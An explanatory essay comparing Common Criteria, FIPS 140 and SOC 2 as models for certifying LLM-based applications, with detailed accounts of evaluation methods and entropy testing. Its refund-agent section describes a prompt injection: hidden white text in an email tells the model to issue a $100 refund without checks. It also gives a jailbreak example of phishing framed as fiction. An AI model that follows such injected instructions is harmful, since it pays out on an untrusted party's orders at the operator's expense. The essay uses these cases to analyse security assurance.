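# What Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and SOC 2 suggest about certifying LLM-based applications

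## What is being certified, and what does a certificate say?

In security certification, an independent body examines a product, or the company behind it, against published requirements and puts its finding in writing. Governments rely on it when choosing firewalls, smart cards and encryption devices, as do companies when choosing suppliers to hold their data. The three best-known regimes are Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products; FIPS 140, a United States government standard for the hardware and software that encrypts data; and SOC 2, a kind of audit report that accountants write about companies that run services for others.

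All three regimes are older than the large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. In an LLM-based application, ordinary software passes inputs to an LLM and acts on its outputs. Vendors now build such applications to answer customers, screen job applicants and spend money. Buyers want to know whether they can trust them, and the older regimes are an obvious place to look for a method.

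### The vocabulary

The general name for this activity is conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's terms, defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The result therefore depends on which requirements are specified. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, even if the pot meets it. The evaluation boundary is the line between what somebody examined and what they assumed, which in this example falls between the cord and the heating element.

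An assessment starts with evidence in the form of test results, documents, samples or proofs. Somebody reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the requirements hold. Issuing a statement that they do is called attestation. When the manufacturer issues the statement, Carnahan and Phelps call it a supplier's declaration of conformity. They see a place for such declarations where a failure would do little damage, or where regulators can punish the supplier or pull bad products from the market. When a body independent of both maker and user issues the statement, it is a certification.

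The buyer hopes certification will provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that a security claim is true. ISO's definition of attestation, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces for a European data-sharing project, includes a note that such assurance provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

FIPS 140 and SOC 2 each use their own terms. FIPS 140 uses "validation" for what ISO calls certification. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* describes the process: an independent laboratory tests an encryption module, then a programme run jointly by the US and Canadian governments reviews the laboratory's submission and validates the module. SOC 2 produces no certificate. As arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a reference work for software architects, points out, a licensed accountant signs an examination report, which gives an opinion that the reader must interpret.

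Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and SOC 2 involve the same few roles. The vendor makes a claim and supplies evidence, the evaluator examines it, the certifier issues the result, and an accreditation body vouches for the evaluator's competence. The scheme is the set of rules that binds them. The table shows who fills each role, based on information from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's Common Criteria programme; NIST; and *System and Organization Controls*, a page by the American accountants' institute (AICPA) on its audit services.

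| Role | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Product developer | Maker of the encryption module | Management of the service company |
| Evaluator | Accredited laboratory | Accredited laboratory | Accounting firm |
| Certifier | National certification body | Joint US–Canadian programme | None; the accounting firm signs its own opinion |
| Check on the evaluator | Accreditation, plus review by the certifier | Accreditation, plus review by the certifier | Professional standards, licensing and peer review |

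The chain of assessment has to end somewhere, and Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditation bodies, although in some regional and international arrangements they also assess one another. In Common Criteria, the developer hires the laboratory, an arrangement that critics have long objected to.

### Product, component, organisation

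*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts on two certification standards, describes a range from requirements on the product, through requirements on how developers build and maintain it, to requirements on the organisation. Common Criteria is at the product end, since each certificate covers one version of a product, such as a firewall. FIPS 140 certifies cryptographic modules, which are usually components of a larger product but can also be whole products. SOC 2 is near the organisation end, because the auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls over the system it uses to provide its service.

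A certificate at one point on this range does not carry over to another. NIST's *Validated Modules* tells buyers to ask for a signed letter in which the seller declares that the product contains a validated module, cites the certificate number, and confirms that this module provides *all* the cryptographic services in the product. Without the last assurance, a seller could truthfully advertise a validated module while other, untested code encrypted the customer's data. NIST treats data under unvalidated encryption as if it were plain text.

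The same caution applies at the level of the company, since one with excellent controls over its staff and servers can still ship a vulnerable product.

### Why buyers want certificates, and what they get

Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, observes in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations go wrong, that a government agency buying a router cannot in practice audit its internals. The seller knows much more. Economists call a market with this gap a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Careful sellers are at a disadvantage in such a market because buyers cannot tell which products are better.

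Suppose that half the products in a market are well defended and worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, while the other half are worth $40,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average, $70,000. A vendor whose defences raise its costs to $80,000 a year per customer cannot sell at that price and leaves the market. Only the poor products remain, and the offer falls to $40,000. A certificate that only the careful vendor could earn would let it sell for up to $100,000, leaving up to $20,000 a year per customer to pay for the certificate. If the careless vendor can get the certificate just as cheaply, buyers still cannot tell the products apart.

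These numbers are invented, but evaluation is expensive. According to Patel, a Common Criteria evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. At $200,000, it would use up a year's margin from ten customers at $20,000 each.

According to Patel, a Common Criteria certificate means only that an accredited laboratory used the standard method to examine one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in the vendor's own claim document, and that a national body reviewed the work. It does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities. If the vendor drew the evaluation boundary narrowly, the features that customers use most may lie outside it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says its certificates are neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

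The Centre's bulletins show that "one version" is meant literally. On October 23, 2026, it warned of critical vulnerabilities affecting the certified build of Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance (version 13.1, build 37.241). It advised users to move to build 37.282 or later, and noted that this newer version had no Common Criteria certificate.

Patel complains that evaluators learn far more than buyers are told. Evaluators know which requirements they tested hard and which they barely touched, but the certificate shows only whether the product was certified, and the detailed technical report stays unpublished. SOC 2 has nearly the reverse problem. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Labor Department's website, the fuller "type 2" report includes the auditor's tests and their results, but only the service company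 and outsiders who already know the system and its risks may use it. Customers who meet those conditions can read the details, but the service company doesn't really pass or fail.

### The parts of an LLM-based application

An LLM-based application consists of a model and several other parts around it. People tend to talk about the model, but the application's vendor often did not make it. A typical vendor rents access to another company's model, and its software sends text over a network to that company's servers and gets text back.

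The system prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions ("You handle customer service for a kitchenware shop..."), which the software sends with every request. Retrieved documents are passages, such as a returns policy, that the software looks up and adds to the request to give the model relevant facts. Tools are functions, such as a database search or a payment, that the model can call through the software. Filters scan the model's inputs and outputs. Ordinary code, which does exactly what its programmers wrote, connects all of these parts.

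Security practitioners already find problems in most of these places. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, updated its list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the ten entries. Supply chain risks concern parts that come from outside, such as a rented model. "Vector and embedding weaknesses" concern the index behind the document search, "excessive agency" concerns the tools, and "improper output handling" concerns the code that receives the model's answer.

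### One email through the refund agent

A retailer might buy a customer-service application, here called the refund agent, that reads 100,000 emails a month, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $100. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked, and gives the order number.

1. Ordinary code receives the email, and a filter scans it for spam and for familiar attack phrases.
2. The code assembles one long text from the system prompt, the relevant paragraph of the returns policy and the customer's email, and sends it to the model.
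3. The model's output is a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order.
4. The code runs the lookup, adds the result (one kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago) to the text and sends the whole of it back.
5. The model's next output is a request to refund $38. The code checks that the format is right and the sum is no more than $100, then tells the payment system to pay.
6. The model drafts a reply, a second filter checks it for other customers' data, and the code sends it.

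The model only produces text, and the code acts on that text to issue refunds. But in this design, only the model assesses whether the customer is owed a refund.

Now suppose the reply promises the money within three days, when the retailer's policy is five. The model wrote a plausible but false sentence without anyone attacking the system, an error OWASP classifies as "misinformation". If this happened in one email out of every thousand, 100 customers a month would get the wrong date and a few would complain, which the retailer could tolerate.

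A second email arrives about a kettle that the sender bought eight months ago, so the return deadline has long passed. Under the signature, in white text on a white background, is a note supposedly from the retailer's head office. It says that the deadline is suspended this week and that $100 should be refunded without checking the order. The code puts this note in the same text as the system prompt and the returns policy. If the model follows the note, it outputs a well-formed request to refund $100. The code finds that the format is valid and the sum is within the limit, so it pays the refund.

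This is a prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or file that the model treats as an instruction although it came from an untrusted source. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a similar example, a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. David C explains that the model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Many writers call the email trick *indirect* injection and keep *direct* injection for a user who types the overriding instruction straight into the application. With the refund agent the two are nearly the same, since the person who writes the email is also the user.

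An injected instruction can look harmless. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system in which an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception if it comes from an authenticated administrator. Similarly, a manager may suspend the retailer's deadline, but a customer may not. Recognising the attack therefore requires knowing who gave the instruction, which white text in an email does not reliably show.

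A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although the two often appear together. It is a user's input that makes a model do what its developer meant it to refuse; course notes at LMU (Loyola Marymount University) describe it as getting past safety guardrails and content filters. For example, a user could jailbreak the refund agent by getting it to write a phishing message presented as a scene for a novel. The developer wants the agent to refuse that request whoever makes it. Issuing refunds, however, is the agent's job, and the injection gets it to do that job on the wrong person's orders.

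The injection also differs from the wrong delivery date because a sender can deliberately make it happen more often. A sender who finds wording that works can use it again, from a thousand addresses if necessary. A thousand emails are 1% of the month's traffic, and if every one succeeded, the retailer would lose $100,000.

Public data are not much help in estimating how likely prompt injection is. OWASP's practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the foundation concedes it would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts would look much the same if practitioners were overestimating the danger.

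So the retailer is in the same position as the agency with the router. It cannot inspect the refund agent, it has no accident record from which to price the risk, and the vendor knows more than it does. The vendor may have a valid FIPS 140 certificate for the module that encrypts the emails and a sound SOC 2 report with no exceptions, but the retailer would still not know whether white text on a white background could get the agent to pay out $100. What would a certificate for the refund agent have to include to be worth paying for?

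## How does Common Criteria evaluate a product?

Of the three regimes, Common Criteria comes closest to what the retailer needs, because it examines the product itself. The vendor writes down what its product is supposed to withstand, and the laboratory checks whether the product matches that document. There is no fixed list of things that every secure product must do, so much depends on what the vendor writes. Patel evaluated network and server products, so a router is the example here.

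### The Security Target

The router's vendor starts by writing the Security Target, which states the claims to be checked. It describes the Target of Evaluation, the part of the product being evaluated, and lists threats, such as an outsider taking over the administrator's connection, and assumptions, such as a locked room for the hardware. The vendor derives two kinds of requirement from these. Functional requirements state what the router must do, for example refuse connections that use an obsolete encryption protocol. Assurance requirements state what evidence the vendor must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. Both kinds come mainly from catalogues in the standard, ISO/IEC 15408, so different vendors describe the same function in the same words.

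The vendor can also exclude a function from the evaluation by assuming that it works. If the Security Target states that a company directory handles logins, nobody tests the logins. Patel accepts that each such step may be reasonable, but says that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". A vendor of the refund agent could exclude the model in this way, by putting the payment code inside the boundary and assuming that the model requests only justified refunds.

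The standard's general rules do not prevent a vendor from having trivial properties evaluated rigorously. In the introduction to the current edition, ISO (2026) warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods "can result in meaningless evaluation results". ISO leaves national authorities and buyers to check for these problems.

### In the laboratory

The evaluator first checks the Security Target for gaps and contradictions, then turns to the router. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, breaks each assurance requirement into work units, small numbered tasks that each need a recorded result. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the 2022 edition of this methodology, has eleven work units for the form of independent testing that most evaluations use. The evaluator confirms that the router being tested has the same version reference as the one in the Security Target and is properly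 installed, if necessary by setting it up using only the vendor's instructions. Next, the evaluator reruns a sample of the vendor's own tests. If the results differ from the vendor's and the vendor cannot explain why, the evaluator may have to enlarge the sample. The evaluator then designs new tests that exercise most of the router's interfaces at least once, and records each in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.

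Patel gives an example of what such tests catch. A Security Target lists twelve cipher suites, the combinations of algorithms that two computers can use to encrypt a connection. The computers agree on one suite in an opening exchange called the handshake. The evaluator's machine offers the device one suite at a time and records that it accepts only nine.

According to Patel, vendors rarely intend this. They copy Security Targets from an earlier product, or write them from specification sheets instead of the software they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the setup steps for the certified configuration switch off a feature that the Security Target claims. Testing of the affected requirements stops, and the vendor amends the Security Target, which reopens the review. If the vendor deletes the three missing suites from the Security Target, the claim becomes true without any change to the device.

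The laboratory records its verdicts in an Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to the national scheme. A certifier reviews the work, asks questions and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. The scheme publishes the Security Target and a shorter certification report, but keeps the technical report confidential. The hundreds of thousands of dollars and the months to years that Patel cited in October 2026 cover all of this, including the rounds of correction between laboratory and vendor.

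### The seven levels

Vendors can choose how deep the examination goes. The traditional scale has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which are ready-made packages of assurance requirements. Each level builds on the requirements of the one below, adding to them or tightening them. The 2022 edition kept the levels from version 3.1 of the standard, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide by the evaluation laboratory atsec. They remain in the 2026 edition.

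| Level | Official name | Main additions | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluator tests some functions against a basic description of the interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design; the vendor's own test results, which the evaluator samples | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Vendor tests cover all the security interfaces; checks on the development site | Basic |
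| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design; access to source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a notation with fixed syntax and meaning; well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy; mapping of the whole source code to the design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specification and design, with proofs that they correspond; evaluator reruns every vendor test | High |

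A plus sign after the level, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added at least one requirement from outside the package. The number measures how thoroughly the product was examined, so an EAL4 router with few claims may protect its owner less than an EAL2 router with many.

### Exact conformance

Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) certificates are hard to compare because the vendor writes the test plan and the evaluator measures its coverage against the vendor's description of the product. Two routers can both hold EAL4 certificates even though their laboratories checked quite different claims.

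The United States has stopped using the levels, partly for this reason. Its scheme evaluates each product against a Protection Profile, a published set of requirements for a class of products, such as network devices or databases. Under exact conformance, the Security Target must contain all of the profile's requirements and no others, with choices only where the profile offers them. The profile comes with prescribed tests for each requirement. Common Criteria also has looser forms of conformance. Under "strict" conformance a vendor may add requirements, and under "demonstrable" conformance it may meet the profile in an equivalent way.

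With exact conformance, a buyer comparing two certified routers knows that both passed tests for the same core requirements. Vendors can also run the published tests themselves before paying a laboratory. The drawback is a shallower evaluation. A vendor that has proved parts of its code correct gets no credit for it, because the profile has no place for such a claim. The prescribed tests also check each requirement separately. Patel gives the example of a device that lets a client resume an earlier encrypted session and also checks whether certificates have been revoked. No prescribed test covers a client resuming a session after a certificate has been revoked.

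ISO (2022) calls these approaches attack-based and specification-based evaluation. The standard has included exact conformance since its 2022 edition. The approaches can overlap, since a profile can require exact conformance and also set an assurance level, as the database profile discussed below does.

### Vulnerability analysis

Most of an evaluation checks that the product meets the claims in its Security Target. In vulnerability analysis, the evaluator looks for ways around those claims. The standard defines five grades of this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first grade, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws in the product and its components, then tests whether any can be exploited. At the second, the evaluator also reads the vendor's design documents for weak points, without a set plan. The third adds a focused analysis, in which the evaluator follows up anything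 that looked suspicious earlier, such as a needlessly complex interface. At the fourth and fifth, the evaluator must plan which evidence to examine and how, and must cover all of the design evidence.

The grades also set how much the evaluator should know. Under the 2022 methodology, evaluators at the two lowest grades need to know what is available from security mailing lists and regular vulnerability bulletins, but not particular conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they must search those papers and theses as well.

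Evaluators search public vulnerability databases by component name. CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), an instruction from Sweden's certification body, requires them to do this for every identifiable component of the product. A component that the vendor has not disclosed is hard to identify, and Patel points out that the search then misses its known flaws.

When evaluators find a possible attack, they score the effort it takes, which the methodology calls attack potential. They often estimate this effort instead of completing the attack. The points below come from the 2022 edition, but ISO (2026) published a new edition on May 19, 2026.

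| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
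| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made 7; several custom-made kinds 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points and looks up the total. A successful attack makes the product fail the evaluation only if its total is low enough for the level the vendor chose.

| Total | Attack potential | Levels at which a successful attack fails the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 and above |
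| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL5 and above |
| 20–24 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

The methodology concedes that nobody has proved these values mathematically, and lets national schemes adjust them for particular technologies.

It also works through an attack on a system whose users log in with a numeric code at unguarded terminals. A code must have at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, less seven rising and seven falling runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong try, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five tries every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking the terminal. On average, finding the code takes 2,513 tries, or about 42 hours.

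The attacker is a layman (0) with public information (0) and standard equipment (0) who needs less than a week (1). The example treats access to the terminals as easy (1), so the total is 2, although the published example gives the total as 1 and rates the attack as less than Basic, a rating that is not in the table. Strictly, "easy" means less than a day of access, so 42 hours at a terminal should count as moderate (4), for a total of 5. The system fails at every level with either total.

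An attack by an expert (6) who works for a month (4) with public information, unlimited access and an ordinary laptop scores 10, one point too many to count as Basic. Even if the evaluator showed that it worked, the product could still pass at EAL1, EAL2 or EAL3, with the flaw recorded as a "residual" vulnerability. The same is true if the expert needs only an afternoon but uses specialised equipment (4), which under the methodology includes hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. An attack by a merely proficient attacker (3) who has obtained sensitive design documents (7) also scores 10. Resistance to "basic" attack potential therefore leaves out many attackers that a bank or a ministry should expect.

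The score can also fall after the certificate is issued. If the expert publishes the month's work as a script, a layman can run it in a day with public information and standard equipment, so the attack scores 0. The methodology states that freely distributed tools let unskilled attackers use advanced techniques, but the evaluator has to score the attack as it stands during the evaluation.

### Editions, Europe and recognition abroad

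ISO published the fifth edition of Part 1 of the standard in May 2026. Its foreword lists revised terminology, clearer rules for claiming conformance, and corrections. CCUF (2026), the forum of Common Criteria users, had complained in a March letter that its members had to consult 263 pages of errata to apply the 2022 edition. The letter also mentions three ISO work items on AI: one on evaluating AI-based technology, one to extend the standard and its methodology to AI functions, and one to apply attack potential to deep learning.

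In the European Union, a common scheme called EUCC has replaced the national ones. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". atsec's own certification body may issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4, which atsec equates with "high" and with EAL5 on the traditional scale.

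Outside the EU, an arrangement among more than thirty countries lets a vendor certify a product once and sell it in all of them, but limits the level of evaluation they recognise. The mark on CSEC's *Common Criteria Certificate* for an Oracle database limits recognition to components up to EAL2, plus the requirements on how a vendor handles reported flaws. A vendor that pays for EAL5 cannot count on other members to recognise the additional evaluation.

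### Reading a certificate: Oracle AI Database 26ai

That Oracle certificate is worth reading closely because the product has "AI" in its name. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, issued it on December 17, 2025, for one version of the database (23.26.0 with the October 2025 patches), at EAL2 with an added requirement on flaw reporting. The evaluation still followed version 3.1 of the standard. CSEC's *Certification Report* (2025) names Combitech as the laboratory and lists the Protection Profile with which the Security Target claims exact conformance, a collaborative profile for database systems from March 2023.

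The Security Target contains five threats. In plain terms, somebody might:

- read or change the database's security settings without logging in;
- bypass its protection mechanisms;
- reach stored data without logging in;
- recover data left behind when storage passes from one user to another;
- log in properly and then reach data that the policy denies them.

These are the classic worries about a database. None of them concerns a model's output or instructions hidden in a stored document.

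There are eight assumptions. The hardware is physically protected. Administrators are competent, follow the manuals, and are neither careless nor hostile. Users are properly authorised and sufficiently trained. The server runs no general-purpose software beyond what the database needs. Other trusted systems work correctly, the information they supply is accurate, and something outside the product protects the connections between them. A customer who doubts any of these assumptions should not rely on the certificate.

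The evaluation excluded a lot for a product of this kind. The laboratory evaluated only password logins, leaving out Kerberos and public-key authentication, which large organisations often use. The evaluation also excluded Oracle's cloud-hosted version and two of its stronger access-control products, Database Vault and Label Security. The evaluators ran their tests with and without these two products switched on, and the tests passed either way, but they did not evaluate the products themselves.

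Oracle ran its own test scripts between October 31 and November 4, 2025, and all of them passed. Combitech tested the entire interface through which programs send queries. Its penetration testing consisted of a port scan, which looks for network services that should not be open, and an automated scan for known vulnerabilities. Neither found a problem. Oracle's *Start 2026 with Confidence* (2026), the announcement to customers, refers to "independent, rigorous testing". The testing was independent. "Rigorous" is a generous description of the search for vulnerabilities, although two scans are consistent with a claim to resist only basic attack potential.

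The boundary includes the whole database software, so any AI function built into it lies physically inside the boundary, but no security claim covers such a function. The six groups of security functions described in the report are audit, protection of user data, login, management, consistent copying to a second server, and limits on sessions. Apart from the product's name, the report does not mention AI, even among the exclusions. The Security Target could hardly have added claims about AI, since exact conformance bars requirements from outside the profile, and this profile is for databases in general. Oracle also promotes a ready-made container in which customers can run language models privately, but it is not in any of the four configurations that CSEC certified.

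Suppose the retailer keeps its orders in this database, and the refund agent logs in with an account that is allowed to read all of them. An instruction hidden in an email gets the model to request another customer's address. The database receives a valid query from an authorised user and returns the address, without violating any claim on its certificate.

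## How does FIPS 140 validate cryptographic modules and their random number sources?

Under FIPS 140, the government writes the list of requirements a module must meet, whereas a vendor going through Common Criteria writes its own list of claims. The FIPS 140 vendor chooses the module's boundary and which of four levels to aim for, and the standard determines most of the rest.

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptographic jobs, such as encrypting data, signing it and storing keys, inside a defined boundary. It may be a chip, a boxed device or a code library. NIST's list of modules under review on November 24, 2026 includes Apple's encryption software, self-encrypting disk drives, a wireless module from the lock maker Schlage and a security device for postage meters. The refund agent's module would probably be a software library that encrypts customers'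 emails on their way to the company that runs the model.

### The four levels

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), covers eleven areas, including a module's interfaces, user authentication, physical security, key handling and self-tests. The requirements rise over four levels, most visibly in physical security. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, puts basic software-only modules at Level 1 and fully hardened devices at Level 4.

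| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components; software on a general-purpose computer can qualify |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, such as a broken seal |
| 3 | The device detects an opened cover and erases its keys |
| 4 | The device responds to penetration from any direction and withstands abnormal temperatures and voltages |

A module's overall level is its lowest level in any applicable area, so vendors like to mention a higher level in one area. For example, an Apple module in the queue has "SL2/PHY3" in its name, meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

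Unlike an EAL, a FIPS 140 level grades how much protection the module must provide, which is closer to what buyers assume a rating means. But the levels mostly concern attackers who have physical access to the device. They give less assurance against attackers who send it permitted commands, which is how researchers extracted keys from the IBM 4758, a device with Level 4 hardware.

### Exact answers

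The evidence for a validation comes in two layers, tests of the algorithms and tests of the module that contains them.

AES, the standard American cipher, combines a key with a 16-byte block of data to produce another 16-byte block. Each combination of key and block has exactly one correct output, so code that produces anything else does not implement AES. In the AES standard's worked example, written in hexadecimal, the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f turns the block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff into 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a.

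NIST tests implementations of cryptographic algorithms by checking their outputs. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes client software that obtains data from NIST's server and uploads the results, which the server compares with the correct ones. Some approved algorithms, such as ECDSA, a common method of signing data, have no single correct output because they use a fresh random number each time. For ECDSA, the server uses the matching public key to check whether the signature is valid.

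Algorithm testing produces the most objective evidence in any of the three regimes. Two laboratories that test the same AES code will reach the same verdict because the test requires no judgment. Attack scores in Common Criteria rest on an evaluator's estimates, and SOC 2 ends in an accountant's opinion.

A 16-byte block has 2^128 possible values, so any batch of test inputs covers only a tiny fraction of them. This matters less for accidental errors, since a mistake in the cipher's core steps corrupts nearly every output. But a bug that affects one input in a trillion could still pass, as could a back door triggered by a single chosen input.

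### The module around the algorithms

An accredited laboratory then examines the module as a whole against a companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24759. Celi and colleagues sort its test requirements by the evidence they call for: vendor documents, the module's source code, or running the module and watching what it does. This examination involves more judgement than the algorithm tests, and the government programme's review of the laboratory's report can take several rounds. The vendor still cannot remove an inconvenient requirement, whereas the vendor with nine working cipher suites could do so by amending its Security Target.

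A FIPS 140 certificate is short. The one NIST issued for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, lists the module's type (software), overall level (1) and expiry date (November 12, 2031). It marks physical security as not applicable and links each approved algorithm to its test record. The certificate holds only when the module is "operated in approved mode", meaning the configuration in which the library uses only approved algorithms. It gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

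That second caveat matters because AES gives the correct output even for a key of sixteen zero bytes. Correct outputs show that the implementation works, but not whether an attacker could guess the key.

### Testing something random

Modules make their own keys from random numbers, so those numbers have to be unpredictable. Most of a random number generator is nevertheless a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short, unpredictable seed into a long stream of bits. NIST can test this algorithm, listed on the Go certificate as "Counter DRBG", by exact answers like any other. Only the seed has to come from a non-algorithmic component, the entropy source, which NIST tests differently.

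*Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), known as SP 800-90B, sets out the method. Every entropy source relies on a noise source, which may be dedicated hardware, such as a ring oscillator (a circuit whose timing jitters slightly), or non-physical, such as system timings or a user's mouse movements. An optional conditioning step can then reduce bias in the raw output. No later step can compensate for a failed noise source.

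The vendor first has to explain the source in writing: how it works, where the unpredictability comes from, and how much entropy each sample should contain, with a technical argument for the figure. The measure is min-entropy:

H = −log₂(p_max)

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has p_max = 1/2, so H is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70.7% of the time has H = 0.5 bits. Min-entropy is stricter than Shannon entropy, the average measure that most textbooks use. Suppose a source outputs zero half the time and a random 128-bit number the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit because an attacker who always guesses zero is right half the time.

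### A million samples and a thousand restarts

The method then requires at least 1,000,000 raw samples, taken before any conditioning and preferably in one unbroken run. The laboratory can collect them, watch the vendor collect them, or accept data the vendor prepared in advance if it comes with a signed statement that the collection followed a documented procedure.

If the vendor claims that the samples are independent and have the same distribution, the laboratory tests the claim, partly by shuffling the data 10,000 times and checking whether the original order looks unusual. If the vendor makes no such claim, or the data contradict it, the laboratory runs ten different estimators and keeps the lowest entropy estimate. Four of them try to predict each sample from the ones before it. The simplest of the ten counts the most common value and allows for sampling error. If heads came up 707,107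 times in a million flips, it uses the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, about 0.7083, and estimates 0.498 bits of entropy per flip instead of 0.5.

The vendor's own figure also enters the calculation, but it can lower the initial estimate, not raise it. For example, a vendor might claim 6 bits of min-entropy for each 8-bit sample from its source. The laboratory estimates 5.2 bits per sample from whole samples. When it treats the same data as a string of single bits, it estimates 0.7 per bit, or 5.6 per sample. The initial estimate is the lowest of the three per-sample figures, 5.2.

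A single long run of samples can miss a serious fault in which the source starts in nearly the same state each time the device powers on and only later becomes unpredictable. The restart test checks for this. The tester restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart, giving a table with a row for each restart and a column for each sample position. With a faulty source, every row may look random while the first column contains almost the same value throughout.

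The laboratory first checks whether any value appears too often in any row or column. Then it estimates min-entropy again, once reading the table by rows and once by columns. If the results are 5.0 and 4.4, the example source gets 4.4. If the column estimate had been 2.5, less than half of the initial 5.2, the source would have failed.

Turan and colleagues set the threshold for the check on common values so that a sound source would fail about 1% of the time, and they model the count of the most common value with a binomial distribution. UL (2018), a testing company, pointed out in its comments that this distribution describes a value chosen beforehand, while the test uses whichever value turns out to be most common. With a binary source, that could be 0 or 1. The approximation was poor in UL's simulations. The mistake would make good sources fail more often than intended, so it harms vendors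 more than users.

The statistical tests are not enough without the written explanation. Suppose a device encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES under a fixed secret key, resuming where it left off after each restart. A million of its outputs would earn a nearly perfect score, although anybody with the key could predict every one. The rules therefore bar a noise source whose output follows a known algorithmic rule, and a laboratory can establish that only by understanding the design. Turan and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach assumes the developer has made a good-faith effort.

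### Health tests in the field

The tests described so far are done on a sample device in a laboratory. A change in temperature or an electric field can disrupt a noise source, so every entropy source must also test itself in use. It checks at least 1,024 samples at start-up, checks again on demand, and monitors its output continuously while it runs.

The simplest continuous check, the repetition count test, catches a source that has stuck on one value. If the assessed min-entropy is right, each new sample has a chance of at most 2^−H of matching the previous one. A run of C identical samples needs C − 1 matches, so its probability is at most 2^(−H(C−1)). The vendor picks an acceptable false-alarm probability α, and the cutoff is the shortest run that is at least that unlikely:

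C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With H = 0.5 and α = 2^−20 (about one in a million), −log₂(α) is 20, and 20 divided by 0.5 is 40. Adding 1 gives a cutoff of 41 identical samples in a row.

| Min-entropy per sample | Cutoff at α = 2^−20 | Cutoff at α = 2^−40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 41 | 81 |
| 1 bit | 21 | 41 |
| 2 bits | 11 | 21 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 6 |

The recommended range for α lies between the two values in the table, and the right choice depends on how fast the source produces samples. At a million samples a second, a source could raise a false alarm as often as once a second with α = 2^−20, or about once in 13 days with α = 2^−40.

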